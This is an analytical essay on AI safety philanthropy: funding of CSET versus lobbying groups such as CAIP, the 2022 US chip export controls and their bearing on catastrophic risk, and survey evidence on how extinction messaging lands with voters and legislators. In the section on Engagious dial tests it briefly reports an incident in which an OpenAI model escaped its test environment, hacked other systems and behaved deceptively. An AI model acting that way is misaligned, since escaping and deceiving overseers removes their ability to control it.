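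Green-Lowe's best point is that he could not find a funder that scored AI governance grants against detailed written standards. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgment and awareness of risks, but it did not explain in its letter how CAIP had done on each. None of the six mentions talk of extinction, though a grantmaker who disliked such talk could call it poor strategic judgment. Written scores would at least have let applicants see whether speaking candidly about extinction was costing them funding.

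### How little goes to advocacy

The former employee estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, meaning attempts to persuade officials to adopt particular policies. Someone familiar with the field gave a best guess of 2.5 percent. That would be $20 million a year, since the employee thought donors and companies spent roughly $800 million a year on AI safety. But the employee's ranges were 1 to 15 percent for the share and $400 million to $2 billion for the total, so spending on direct advocacy could be anywhere from $4 million to $300 million a year.

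Green-Lowe estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, which would make about a quarter of these people advocates. The ratio sounds less extreme than the other estimate because it leaves out technical research. Both estimates suggest that advocates are a minority, but neither shows that funders penalize groups for talking openly about extinction, since researchers can write about it often and lobbyists can avoid mentioning it.

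American tax law explains part of the imbalance. Groups that mainly lobby usually register under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Donors cannot deduct gifts to them, and many foundations and workplace giving programs cannot fund them at all. A charity that gives them too much can lose its own tax status. CAIP had registered this way so it could campaign for specific laws and candidates. A research center that said the same things about extinction would have had many more potential donors.

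Funders also worry that advocacy can backfire. A clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan cause or produce a bad law that lasts for decades. This kind of uncertainty about whether an action will help or harm made Muehlhauser cautious in 2020. Green-Lowe chose to lobby Congress partly because it so rarely repeals its laws, but that also makes mistakes harder to undo.

Some funders also fear that a weak group will use up officials' limited time. The former employee doubted this. Representative Bill Foster went to a CAIP event where students demonstrated the dangers of AI, and then went to other groups' events. But Green-Lowe had estimated that an average congressional staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, in which case one bad meeting could take up most of that time.

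Donors have still paid for some advocacy. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* lists the successful campaign against a moratorium on state AI laws among the work that relied on philanthropy. But a campaign to protect states' power to make laws does not need to mention extinction, so its funding is little evidence of how donors treat groups that talk about it openly.

### The charge of preferring respectable groups

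Dickens and Oliver Habryka have most directly accused Open Philanthropy of favoring groups that avoid talk of extinction. Dickens guessed that CAIP's openness about existential risk had made donors especially reluctant to fund it, but he admitted that he could not know their motives and that the group might have faults he could not see.

Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. In 2024 he wrote that Open Philanthropy now wanted grantees who would never embarrass it by saying anything weird or controversial. He thought nobody would state this rule, and groups that didn't infer it would get less money. He believed MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and his own organization could no longer get Open Philanthropy's support. He called this speculation, and he had a stake in the matter because Lightcone had lost its funding.

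Habryka thought funders found many things besides extinction too controversial, including research on whether AI can be sentient, ties to certain online communities, and any policy work even slightly right of center. He blamed the restriction on right-of-center work on Dustin Moskovitz's support for the Democratic Party. If he was right, a group could lose funding for reasons unrelated to its warnings about AI.

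Another commenter more specifically accused Open Philanthropy of trying to block or restrain people who wanted to explain the risks of AI to policymakers in plain terms. The commenter expected the funder to reply that those people lacked experience, and thought the practice had eased over time. Documented examples would strongly support the charge, but the commenter gave none.

Muehlhauser answered critics after the 2024 election in *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted under his forum name. He said that people could not infer Open Philanthropy's reasons from a refusal to fund, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions. In the previous year, he added, it had also helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors, some of it to groups that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and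 Cari Tuna, had stopped funding. To show that grantees could speak freely, he posted examples of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees criticizing AI companies. He later withdrew two of the names because Open Philanthropy had never funded their employer.

A reader noticed that Muehlhauser had mentioned recommending right-of-center projects to "several funders" without naming Good Ventures. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. He said the limits were much narrower than Habryka claimed and that other donors had money for such work. Habryka replied that other donors rejected most of what Open Philanthropy recommended. The exchange supports part of Habryka's complaint, because a major donor had a political restriction that its staff disclosed only when someone asked. But neither Muehlhauser nor Good Ventures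 described a similar restriction on talk of extinction.

In another quick take, Muehlhauser wrote that he had thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, though he was less sure after taking other people's opinions into account. He wanted people who expected extinction to argue their case "loudly and repeatedly." But he credited most of the concrete progress, such as chip export controls and the network of government AI safety institutes, to people who had worked for years behind the scenes. A grantmaker with these opinions could sincerely welcome public warnings and still spend nearly all the money on quieter work.

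### Outspoken groups that received money

Open Philanthropy has given large sums to groups that were open about extinction. It awarded the Future of Humanity Institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, when Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk was already well known. Dickens counted about $9 million for the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dickens's total does not show how much of the money came after the statement, when renewed funding would be stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerates talk of extinction.

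The table compares these groups with three that lobby. The last column covers only grants that Open Philanthropy had made public by 2025.

| Group | How it speaks about AI | Main activity | Open Philanthropy's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Openly about extinction | Research | £14.9 million in two grants |
| Center for AI Safety | Openly about extinction | Research, with a separate lobbying arm | About $9 million |
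| Americans for Responsible Innovation | About present harms as well as catastrophic ones | Lobbying | A significant grant |
| CAIP | Openly about catastrophe | Lobbying for mandatory audits | Refused |
| PauseAI US | Openly about extinction | Lobbying for a treaty to ban superintelligence | None listed |

Funded and unfunded groups do not differ clearly in how openly they talk about extinction. They differ more in whether they lobby. Among the three lobbying groups, only Americans for Responsible Innovation had a public grant, and its message was the broadest and mildest. That fits the charge that funders favor groups that avoid talk of extinction, but the group also had the largest team working on the issue and more people with traditional policy experience. With so few cases, it is impossible to tell whether the funder chose it for its message or its staff.

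Open Philanthropy may also have become more cautious. Habryka acknowledged that in 2022 it had funded almost everyone on his list, directly or indirectly. He dated the change to 2023 and 2024, after FTX collapsed. The best evidence for his claim would therefore be groups like MIRI that received grants while openly predicting disaster and later could not get them. But MIRI was also moving from mathematical research toward public warnings and calls for a halt during this period, so a funder could have lost interest in its program without objecting to the warnings.

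Other donors have supported some of the groups that Open Philanthropy did not. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has funded both PauseAI and CAIP, and ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence, has also relied on donors other than Open Philanthropy. Some readers of the former employee's account suspected that Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic had made his grantmakers reluctant to support lobbying against AI companies. But Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic, and the fund that distributes much of his money supported both PauseAI and CAIP. A donor with a stake in an AI company can therefore still fund such lobbying, though the stake could affect which rules the donor finds reasonable.

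### The 2026 grants and Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's spending has grown a lot since CAIP closed. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's budget is at most $40 million, so a group that only that fund will support can get very little of the available money.

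The AI grants that Coefficient Giving chose to describe went to research. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, got $68 million over three years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The announcement describes no grants for lobbying, but it mainly covers technical work, and funders do not always publicize political grants. Coefficient Giving also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which partly addresses Green-Lowe's complaint that grantmakers lacked political experience.

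One of the grants counts against Habryka's account. In 2024 he guessed, with considerable doubt, that Redwood Research could no longer get the funder's support. In 2026 the funder's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, writes openly about AI takeover. Either Habryka was wrong about Redwood or the funder's attitude has changed since he wrote.

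Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, the call for founders that opened in September 2026, asks applicants to "take a direct shot" at reducing global catastrophic risks. It says that staff will automatically filter out proposals that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. CSET's goals in 2019 did not mention catastrophe, so an application based on them might fail this test. Within Tailwind, at least, applicants have to connect their work to the fear of catastrophe that some governance groups had removed from their mission statements, though they do not have to use the same words in public.

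Tailwind's largest grants can exceed $200 million, and its lowest tier, $200,000 to $2 million, would have covered CAIP's entire cost. Coefficient Giving also offers a bounty to people who refer successful founders. Advocacy is not off limits in principle, since in December 2025 Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* listed advocacy in neglected countries among the gaps he wanted founders to fill. He attributed such gaps mainly to a shortage of promising applications.

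So far, the changes have been in the amount of money and the bluntness of the funder's language. None of the 2026 grants described in its announcement pays for an open campaign in Congress for strict limits on AI. Tailwind tells new groups in its guidance that they can work through a sponsor with charitable status, but the guidance does not mention lobbying organizations like CAIP. The former employee prepared a package of CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. An application from a successor with experienced lobbyists and the same warnings would test the charge better than CAIP did.

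## Whether the national security framing lowers or raises catastrophic risk

The Center for AI Policy could not get a bill through Congress, but several people from CSET joined the Biden White House and helped write the October 2022 export controls, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, describes the controls as the most expansive American export control action in decades.

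These controls are the best available test of whether a national security agenda serves a donor who fears catastrophe, because a funded center's research bore on actual policy. But it is hard to tell whether they lower or raise catastrophic risk, since the same rule could give careful developers more time or make everyone hurry.

### The chokepoints CSET identified

Factories called *fabs* print circuits onto silicon by *photolithography*, which shines light through a patterned plate. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean better chips. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), Saif Khan, a research fellow at CSET, looked for the equipment that China most needed and could not make, and settled on photolithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet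 light and costs more than $100 million. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next best kind.

Khan estimated that without imported tools, Chinese fabs would eventually be able to make 90-nanometer chips at best, while leading AI chips were typically at 16 nanometers or below. He also warned that under controls, toolmakers would lose sales and might move abroad, and China could retaliate.

Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) turned this analysis into detailed advice. It added other chokepoints, including the patterned plates and light-sensitive coatings used to make chips and the software used to design them, where American companies had 96 percent of the market. It recommended that the producing countries refuse licenses to Chinese fabs by default, because officials who judged applications case by case usually approved them. It also compared several cutoffs. If these countries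 withheld the tools for chips of 45 nanometers and below, the chips that China could still add capacity for would be about 25 times as costly to use as the best ones. With a cutoff of 16 nanometers, they would be only five times as costly, but China would find it harder to replace the missing tools.

For finished chips, Khan recommended nearly the opposite. The allies should refuse them to the Chinese military, supercomputing centers and human rights violators, but sell them freely for peaceful commercial use. China would then stay dependent on imports, and the allies could cut off a dangerous user later. Chinese companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on foreign chips, far more than their government's $15 billion in annual subsidies, so a broad ban could badly damage the American chip industry.

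One boxed proposal in the paper addresses a concern close to the original donor's. Khan suggested that governments require reports on who buys the chips needed to train the most advanced AI. Governments could then restrict anyone whose unsafe development might "prompt a race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems."

### From the reports to the rules

The best account of how the rules came about is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. One of its sources, Gregory Allen of CSIS, named CSET and the National Security Commission on AI as the two most influential institutions outside the government. Congress had created the commission, though, and the two institutions were not fully independent of each other, because Jason Matheny sat on the commission while he ran CSET.

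By 2021 Khan, Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had all moved from CSET into the administration. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. Khan worked on chips at the National Security Council and later became the commerce secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*.

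Critics have drawn a stronger conclusion. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) describes longtermists as key players in the decision. Its follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), says the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. The follow-up's evidence is that people in positions to influence the policy had earlier written in favor of such controls. That makes influence likely, but "directed" overstates it, because the administration had other reasons to act and did not follow CSET's published advice on chips.

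| Subject | Khan, January 2021 | The rules from October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Refuse by default, together with the Netherlands and Japan | Refused by default; the United States acted first, and the two allies agreed to follow in January 2023 |
| Finished AI chips | Sell for peaceful commercial use | Refused by default |
| Goods made abroad with American technology | Control narrowly, and only if allies will not cooperate | Controlled from the start |
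| Chips rented through the cloud | Check large customers and require licenses | Left for later |

The first Trump administration had also done much of the groundwork. It put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and, in 2020, extended American jurisdiction to chips that foreign companies made for Huawei with American technology. It also pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales, and the Dutch government let a license for the most advanced machines lapse in 2019, the year of Khan's first paper. Chhabra had served on the National Security Council from 2015 to 2017, according to ITIF's *Tarun Chhabra*, so he did not owe his entry into government to CSET.

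President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. In August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises added urgency to steps already under way.

CSET probably made the controls more precise and may have led to their being adopted sooner. Some tougher policy on Chinese chips would likely have come anyway, because both parties wanted one.

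The purpose also changed between the think tank's research and the White House's policy. CSET's *Supply Chains* lists preserving "a generational lead over peer competitors" as one aim of this research. Weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible." Richard Danzig had warned against a very similar attitude in the report that shaped CSET's founding grant.

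### How controls could lower the risk

A lead gives a developer time to be careful. A company one month ahead of its rivals will fall behind if it spends three months testing a dangerous system, but a company a year ahead will not. Chip controls slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones, so they lengthen the time between the first dangerous system and the second without postponing the first. This helps only if the leader uses that time for safety.

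Controls could also limit the number of developers to watch. Only a few factories can make the best AI chips. Governments that know who buys these chips in bulk also know roughly who could train the most capable systems, and they can block sales to a reckless developer.

The same records could help the United States and China verify an agreement to limit the largest AI systems. IFP's *The H20 Problem* recommends that the Commerce Department track exported chips to enforce its controls. Tracking could also help verify a treaty, as could the on-chip mechanisms that IAPS studied.

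Verification of this kind works only while China runs its AI on chips that the United States and its allies can count. Khan's advice to withhold chipmaking tools but sell the chips would have kept China using such chips. Banning the chips gives China a stronger reason to build a chip industry that outsiders cannot monitor. David Sacks made a commercial version of this argument when he was President Trump's AI adviser, saying it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips. But China was already subsidizing its chip industry heavily before the 2022 rules, so it might have sought independence whatever the United States did.

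### How controls could raise it

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the fullest recent case against the racing mentality. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, as a serious state program to build AGI would require. Yet many American officials believe that China is racing to build AGI and that whoever gets there first will gain lasting dominance. If Washington acts on that belief, China may start racing to build AGI.

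However, one of the article's own sources, Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, explained that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on ever larger systems would not make sense for them. The chip shortage may therefore be one reason China is not racing to AGI, which counts in favor of the controls.

The evidence on cooperation is mostly anecdotal. The second Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance." It came out during a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that this line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The complaint was about the plan's language, not chip controls. In 2026 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, so the controls have not ruled out cooperation.

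The rules may also make war more likely. Phenomenal World (2023) argues that they raise tensions over Taiwan, whose leading chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's semiconductors. A war there would be a disaster even without AI, and both militaries might then rush AI systems into use. China has already retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, including gallium. Khan discussed that response in 2021 but rated the risk to gallium supplies as only moderate.

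The hardest danger to measure is a habit of judging every AI policy by which country is ahead. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the AI safety bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules. Mark Zuckerberg was already using this argument against regulation in 2018, so CSET did not invent it, but a center that treats America's lead as a goal makes it sound more respectable.

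CSET's own researchers can put U.S. technological advantage ahead of stability with China. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Sam Bresnick, who has written on chips for CSET, criticizes the Trump administration for possibly sacrificing "long-term technological advantage for short-term bilateral stability." He was giving a personal view and may be right about the chips. But a donor worried about accidental escalation would count stability between the two countries as a benefit in itself.

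Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the article names among the foundations that seem to have shaped Biden's policy. The donor has thus funded both some of the research behind the controls and an attack on the thinking that produced them. This is better evidence that its grantees act independently than that they follow a single plan.

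### What the controls have done to Chinese labs

The controls have had gaps and have changed over time, so their effect is hard to isolate. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the first rules by making slightly weaker chips for China, and the Commerce Department banned those a year later. In 2025 the Trump administration banned another such chip, the H20, then agreed in August to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

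Nvidia's sales give a rough measure of how much the first two years of the controls mattered. The Wire China reports that Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled from 2022 to 2024, while China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent, which implies that revenue from everywhere else grew about fivefold. Chinese customers were buying far more than before the controls, but their purchases grew more slowly than the rest of the world's. The figures include chips that have nothing to do with AI, and they exclude smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

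Chinese labs kept making progress. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and many Americans took it as a sign that the race was close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers have concentrated on efficiency, wide adoption and putting AI into machines, partly because of constraints on the industry. Chris McGuire, who helped design the US export controls on chips, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that they are working and that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. He knows the subject in detail, but his reputation is also at stake. Both accounts can be true, because a shortage of chips can hold a lab back and also lead it to use the chips it has more efficiently.

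History suggests that the effect may fade. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) examines CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The paper finds that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. It also finds that such systems tend to expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. The current controls have already expanded several times. By January 2025 they had grown into a framework for AI chip sales worldwide, which Nvidia denounced as a "regulatory morass."

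American policy then moved in both directions within a year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote users. Selling chips under supervision is closer to what Khan recommended in 2021 than Biden's ban was, although the administration's stated reason for the change was to strengthen the American technology industry.

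In November the government tightened the rules again by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. These companies had been able to legally use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting them in other countries' data centers. Since November 19, data centers have needed a license for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licenses too, because of the risk that chips will end up in China.

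Khan had described this loophole almost six years earlier and proposed licenses for large purchases of computing power. The resemblance does not show that CSET influenced the rule. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked on this unusual arrangement. BIS justified the rule by citing threats to national security and did not mention accidents or loss of control. Labs take months to train a leading model, so the rule's effect on Chinese AI will not be visible until 2027.

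### Whether the funder changed its mind

In 2019, Open Philanthropy warned against "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority." The dangers it had in mind included "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing the chance if it waits. The warning seems at odds with Berger and Oehlsen's wish in 2025 that democracies keep their advantage in AI.

The two statements are compatible, because a country can protect a lead without pursuing it single-mindedly, and a lead would allow it to slow down when a system looks dangerous. Berger and Oehlsen also still worried about accidental escalation and valued research on how countries could coordinate. One of the bills they cited approvingly was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which they described as a bipartisan proposal to make large developers adopt safety practices. Its title reflects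 how closely safety and American dominance had become linked in Washington.

The emphasis did change, however. The 2025 essay warns that companies racing one another neglect safety, but it does not repeat the warning about governments. The change had a reason connected to catastrophe, because which country leads matters directly to a donor who fears that an authoritarian regime could use AI to entrench itself.

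The change seems to have been gradual, since Khan's research on chip supply chains was already on Muehlhauser's 2020 list of helpful work. CSET had stressed a democratic lead from the start, so the center's and funder's views on this subject grew closer mainly because the funder's views changed.

The funder may have learned from the specialists it paid, or both may have responded to the same events in China. The funder could also have been hearing its own network's opinion repeated, since Open Philanthropy funded RAND as well as CSET, and Matheny went on to lead RAND. Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic has called for tighter controls and would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Nothing public shows that this connection affected the funder's position.

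### What would settle the direction

A simple example shows which facts matter most. Suppose that without controls, China has a 30 percent chance of being first to build a dangerously powerful system, and that controls reduce this to 10 percent. Suppose also that such a system has a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe if Americans build it first and a 15 percent chance if China does. In the last two rows of the table, the controls also change how American developers behave.

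| Case | Risk if Americans are first | Risk if China is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10% | 15% | 11.5% |
| Controls, with no change in behavior | 10% | 15% | 10.5% |
| Controls, and Americans use the lead for safety | 8% | 15% | 8.7% |
| Controls, and Americans hurry | 12% | 15% | 12.3% |

With these invented numbers, the controls do more harm than good if they raise the American figure from 10 percent to just over 11. But for people who think a Chinese victory would be far worse, and put the risk with China first at 50 percent, controls would cut the overall risk from 22 to 14 percent, and American developers would have to become almost twice as dangerous to cancel the gain. Much of the dispute over controls is therefore about how much worse it would be for China to be first.

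The behavior of American developers is easier to study. If a lead makes them more careful, they should test new models for longer when Chinese labs are far behind and cut testing short after a strong Chinese release. The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 is relevant here. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day the model came out, and Sacks then cited the model as proof that the president had been right. Sacks treated a narrower lead as a reason for fewer rules, which suggests that a wider lead might protect them. But officials who judge policy by who is ahead can find a reason to hurry whether the lead is large or small.

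The reversals of 2026 offer a partial experiment. Researchers could compare how quickly Chinese labs improved while they could rent chips abroad with how quickly they improve under the new rule. The comparison would show how much controls delay those labs, but not whether anyone uses the extra time well. Evidence that the rule sped up the race would have to come from the Chinese government's actions, such as concentrating computing power in a national AGI program soon after the rule took effect. The verification argument would gain support only if both governments negotiated an agreement to let inspectors count their chips.

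## Whether mainstream framing has earned the centers trust

Former CSET staff helped write the chip controls, so using the language of national security did not stop officials from listening to them. The strategic case for mainstream framing also assumes that officials will listen to familiar language when they would have dismissed talk of extinction. And it assumes that they will keep listening after they learn who funded the work. An official who feels misled may trust a center less than if its staff had described the worst case at the start.

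The Center for AI Policy is a counterexample to the simplest form of that assumption. Its staff spoke openly about catastrophe and still got hundreds of meetings in Congress, though agreeing to a meeting doesn't mean trusting the staff's advice.

### How voters react to talk of extinction

Critics of existential risk narratives often complain that they distract people from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests that claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The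 New York Times, so their tone was much the same across topics.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be. The table gives the average effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and a dash means no reported result.

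| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people care less about immediate harms. The only sign that they did is the 0.42-point drop in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and was not reproduced in the larger third study. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

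In the experiments, researchers measured participants' opinions right after showing them a few headlines and did not ask whether they trusted the source. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the result also doesn't show how existential narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Congressional committees have limited time for hearings, even though voters can worry about two dangers at once.

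A harmless message may still not persuade anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The average respondent therefore saw each message 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times.

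Jobs scored highest, and children also scored very well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall, though it placed fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Because this method makes messages compete, a low score means only that people preferred the alternatives. Some may still have found the existential messages convincing. The survey did not include competition with China as a theme, so it provides little evidence about CSET's usual subject. It also concerned public campaigns, which CSET does not run. If anything, the results favor groups that write about jobs and children over groups that write about chip licenses.

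Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organizations, want to use everyday worries to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the largest risks. This is the deliberate strategy applied to voters, and it is open because they published their reasons.

Events may matter more than wording. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of *dial tests*, in which focus groups rate a script as they hear it. The first script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that liberals found this script fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.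 After hearing it, participants stopped dismissing talk of future catastrophe as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

Engagious says only that the change was "sizable," and gives no sample size or measured effect. The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanizing. The incident therefore may not explain the whole change.

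A result from the first round helps the centers more, because participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and stronger chip export controls, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Stix and Maas had hoped for this kind of agreement, in which people back the same measure for different reasons. A center that wants such a measure may not first need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction.

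### An experiment on state legislators

The centers mostly write for officials, who may react differently from voters. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment with a nonpartisan AI think tank, emailing each of about 7,300 American state legislators one of six messages chosen at random (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some messages told a story, for example about the growing competition between the United States and China, or about the arrest of Robert Williams, an innocent man whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only described the think tank.

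The researchers then counted the legislators who clicked on the material, registered for a webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent relative to the control message, and expert information did about as well. Messages about economics and geopolitics did no better than messages about social and ethical effects in either party.

So these legislators were just as interested in a wrongful arrest as in security. This counts against choosing to work on national security because officials are expected to care about little else. But none of the messages concerned extinction, so the experiment cannot show what a center would lose by mentioning it. State legislators before ChatGPT may also have had different interests from Pentagon officials today.

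There is little evidence on whether mainstream framing has earned the centers trust. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have surveyed political elites less often than the public or AI experts. Open Philanthropy was therefore relying mainly on the judgment of people who knew Washington when it put more than $100 million into CSET.

### What Politico reported in 2023

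In October 2023 Politico investigated Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the investigation for Fortune. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing an inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three main allies on AI, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was involved in a plan to license AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

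Politico described the fellows as tied to a network that was "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks." Critics feared that this would distract Congress from rules on present harms that would restrain AI companies. Michael Dickens makes nearly the opposite complaint, that CSET publishes little about existential risk. Both complaints can be partly right, because some members of a network can promote concern about catastrophe while its largest think tank writes about chips. But writing about chips did not protect the network from the charge of alarmism, as Politico's investigation shows.

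Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence." "Covertly" is too strong for the grants themselves, because the funder had published its motive years earlier. A congressional aide might not have known that, however.

Some critics thought the real beneficiaries were AI companies. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in the hard-right magazine The New American that drew on Politico's work, quotes the researcher Deborah Raji. She argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply, including those in Open Philanthropy's network. Open Philanthropy did have such ties, since it had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. But it refused to fund the Center for AI Policy, so it was not supporting every group that wanted strict federal approval.

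Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowships. He said Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to Open Philanthropy while they set up their own legal entity, and he denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows.

### The Horizon fellowships

Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had been on CSET's launch team and helped recruit its staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. CSET usually found it safer to hire policy specialists and teach them the basics of AI. This supports part of the drift argument, since CSET's hiring favored conventional specialists,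 but it also shows that a staff member noticed the problem and tried to fix it.

Horizon fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, then look for a government office or think tank to host them. Horizon pays most fellows a base salary of $105,000, and junior fellows $70,000, during placements of one or two years. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government.

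Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He called the relationship with Open Philanthropy "really hands-off." One fellow had helped run a federal program that supplied free COVID tests and masks, work that is hard to connect to concerns about rogue AI.

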